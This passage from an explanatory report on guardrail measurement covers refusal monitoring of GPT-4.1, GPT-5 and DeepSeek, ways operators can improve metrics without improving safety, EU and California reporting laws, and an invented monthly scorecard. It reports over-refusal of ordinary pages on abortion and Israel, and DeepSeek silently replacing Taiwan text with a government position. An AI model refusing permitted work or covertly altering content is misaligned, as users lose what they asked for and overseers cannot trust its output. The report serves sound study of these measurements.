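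The study also found sudden changes that OpenAI hadn't announced. GPT-4.1's refusals on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60% in two weeks in August 2025. In early September, GPT-5's refusals on abortion rose from zero to 20%, a change of only two pages. With 52 categories, five systems and repeated rounds, a few jumps of that size could easily happen by chance. GPT-4.1 refused 173 pages in some rounds but not others, more than the roughly 120 it refused in an average round.

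Dai and colleagues checked a similar rise in GPT-4.1's refusals on abortion by sending the model four pages 100 times each. It explicitly refused "History of abortion" every time, "Abortion" 88 times, "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times and an unrelated control page never. It had not refused "Anti-abortion movements" in the regular rounds. The reruns rule out a one-off fluke, but nobody had run the same test before the rise, so there is no firm baseline. The team concludes that refusals on abortion likely did increase, which seems right. They also noticed that Texas was passing a law on abortion medication that week, but acknowledge that the timing is weak evidence of a connection.

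The measurement method also changed during the study. From August 15, AI Watchman sent shortened versions of pages that the OpenAI models had refused for length, which could lower the refusal rate even if the models stayed the same. GPT-5 also worded its refusals so differently that the team needed an almost entirely new list of phrases to detect them. Evaluators therefore need to record versions of their own methods too. The refusal count also excludes replies that shorten or replace the text without saying so, as DeepSeek did when it replaced a passage about Taiwan with the Chinese government's position. A model that switched from open refusals to unannounced omissions would therefore seem to have become more permissive.

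Monitoring DeepSeek and both OpenAI models weekly for a year would cost roughly $11,000 to $14,000. Sending every request 100 times could raise the cost above $1 million. Repeating only the pages whose results change, along with some controls, would be much cheaper.

### Better figures without better safety

An operator can improve almost any single figure without making its system safer. For example, it could narrow its definition of harm so that 20 of the 100 unsafe requests no longer count, including all five that the guardrail missed. Recall would rise from 95% to 100%, although the guardrail would make the same decisions. Precision would fall from 16% to 13%, because 15 flags that used to count as correct would now count as wrong. A reader who saw both figures would therefore have a reason to ask what changed.

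Denominators are just as easy to change. If the operator starts counting a million automatic background requests, such as those that generate conversation titles, its false-positive rate could fall from 0.05% to 0.025% even though users see as many wrongful blocks as before.

| Figure | How it can improve without better safety | Report it with |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Flag only blatant cases | Recall |
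| Recall | Narrow the definition of harm or drop hard test cases | Precision, and old cases relabelled under the new policy |
| False-positive rate | Count more trivial requests | Share of sessions and users affected |
| Approval requests | Bundle ten commands into one script | Share of planted dangerous actions caught |
| Successful appeals | Make the appeal form hard to find | Precision from a random sample of flags |
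| Recovery score | Apologise more warmly | Share of wrongly blocked users who got what they needed |
| Time to restore | Leave out damage that nobody could undo | Number of incidents never restored |

Some of these changes can be good for other reasons. A sandbox that removes unnecessary approval requests saves people time, for example.

HIIG, a German institute for internet research, found that platforms' transparency reports often present moderation decisions, complaints and automatic deletions separately, without showing how they relate. DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* points out that counts of automated actions don't show which actions were mistakes, because an automated system doesn't log its own mistakes as mistakes. Any measure of how well the system works therefore requires human judgement.

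### What the law requires

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online intermediaries such as social networks must report on their content moderation at least once a year. According to the European Commission, this requirement has applied to all intermediaries since February 17, 2024. Article 15, reprinted in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, calls for "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated moderation. It exempts small companies unless they run a very large platform. The duty applies only to intermediaries, so offering a chatbot doesn't by itself create it.

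Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) pointed out that the Act doesn't define accuracy or specify the data and labels to measure it against. In the example at the start of this section, the faulty update lowers literal accuracy only from 99.95% to 99.93%. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) later introduced standard templates that make reports easier to compare, but companies can still report the results of different moderation policies under the same entry.

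Zornetta (2026) argues that such disclosures mean little unless someone independent can verify them, and considers the Act's audit requirement one of its most significant innovations. Outsiders can also look for contradictions, as *From Reports to Reality* (2025) does with Instagram's disclosures under the Act, treating mismatches as possible signs of misreporting. This can expose errors, but consistent figures may all be based on the same bad labels.

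The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor the systems' performance after release. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, citing delays in technical standards and national oversight. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules now start on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The monitoring duty will have little practical effect before those dates. It requires providers to collect and analyse data but does not require them to publish error rates.

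Since December 2, 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that foreseeably produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material and lack reasonable safeguards. The amending regulation lists refusal training, runtime guardrails and content classifiers as possible safeguards. Under the regulation, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material. A provider would presumably need evidence about recall to show this, though the regulation's explanation of the ban gives no minimum rate.

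The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the operator must refer them to a crisis service. From July 1, 2027, operators must report each year how many referral notifications they issued the previous calendar year, so the first reports should cover 2026. The reports may contain only this count and the operator's protocols, and a state office will publish the data.

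That count will be hard to interpret. If it doubles, the chatbot may have twice as many users, more of them may be in distress, or the detector may have become more sensitive. The count doesn't show whether ten notifications went to ten people or to one, and it leaves out everyone the detector missed. Operators that want readers to understand the number will have to publish the context elsewhere.

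An earlier draft would also have required reports on how often suicidal ideation came up, whether the user or the chatbot raised it, and public summaries of regular outside audits, according to a 2025 California Assembly committee analysis. Adam's Law, which California enacted in September 2026, requires independent audits for chatbots that children can use. Most of its duties begin on July 1, 2027, according to Eichen and Leong's *Adam's Law* (2026). But the public may learn little from the audits because reports submitted to the Attorney General stay confidential, according to CalMatters (2026). The summary in LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) lists no change to the section on yearly reports, so those reports still require only a count of referrals.

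### What companies publish

None of these laws requires a company to publish its chatbot's recall or precision simply because it offers a chatbot. AI companies publish some guardrail figures voluntarily, and some of these are more informative than the figures the law requires.

| Measure | Duty under these laws | Figures that companies have published |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in automated moderation | Yearly, for online intermediaries in the EU | Meta: precision of about 91% for removals on Facebook |
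| Recall | Not specified | Anthropic: 89% of planted commands; OpenAI: 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions |
| Sessions interrupted | None | Anthropic: under 5% at Fable 5's launch |
| Interruptions for approval | None | OpenAI: 3 in a snapshot of 10,000 actions |
| Recovery after a block | None | OpenAI: "more than half" of cases |
| Crisis referrals | Yearly count in California from July 2027 | OpenAI: estimates of users showing signs of distress, not of referrals |

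Meta regularly reports precision with an interval, and Anthropic's figures on account bans and appeals cover a fixed six-month period. But most figures for AI guardrails come from launch announcements and engineering articles, which use different units. For example, Anthropic gave a share of sessions for Fable 5 in June and a relative drop in biology fallbacks in August. Outsiders can't combine these figures into a trend or tell what share of the flags was correct. Companies may have good reasons to withhold thresholds and attack details, but they could publish precision and session rates for each broad category without helping attackers much.

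### A scorecard for one month

This scorecard is for an invented assistant that answers questions and runs commands for a company's staff. The operator updated the guardrail on November 1, 2026 and used version 7 of its policy all month. "Full count" means the operator counted every case, so there is no sampling error.

| Measure | Result | Unit | Sample size | 95% interval | Policy version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
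| Flag rate | 0.079% | Requests | 30,000,000 | Full count | 7 |
| Safety precision | 12% | Flags | 400 | 9–16% | 7 |
| False-positive rate | 0.070% | Harmless requests | Calculated from the 400 labelled flags | 0.067–0.072% | 7 |
| Flag rate on the fixed test set | 0.070% | Stored harmless requests | 100,000 | 0.055–0.088% | 7 |
| Recall on planted cases | 95% | Unsafe requests | 300 | 92–97% | 6 |
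| Unsafe requests among those allowed | 0% | Unflagged requests | 10,000 | 0–0.03% | 7 |
| Sessions with a flag, all staff | 3% | Sessions | 300,000 | Full count | 7 |
| Sessions with a flag, security staff | 30% | Sessions | 4,500 | Full count | 7 |
| Human intervention rate | 5% | Agent turns interrupted | 60,000 | Full count | 7 |
| Dangerous commands that staff caught | 18% | Planted approval prompts | 200 | 13–24% | 7 |
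| Legitimate need met after a false block | 55% | Sessions with a false block | 200 | 48–62% | 7 |
| Safe completion after a block | 60% | Agent tasks with a block | 150 | 52–67% | 7 |
| Median time to restore | 45 minutes | Incidents | 12 | Full count | 7 |

In October the flag rate was 0.060%, precision was 16%, and the guardrail flagged 50 of the 100,000 stored requests instead of 70. The update therefore probably caused the extra flags, and the operator should repair it or reset the threshold. It should first relabel the planted cases, whose labels still follow version 6 of the policy, and use them to check how much the change would reduce recall. Security staff need separate attention because they see flags ten times as often as staff overall. The 5% intervention rate is not reassuring, because staff approved 82% of the dangerous commands planted among their prompts.
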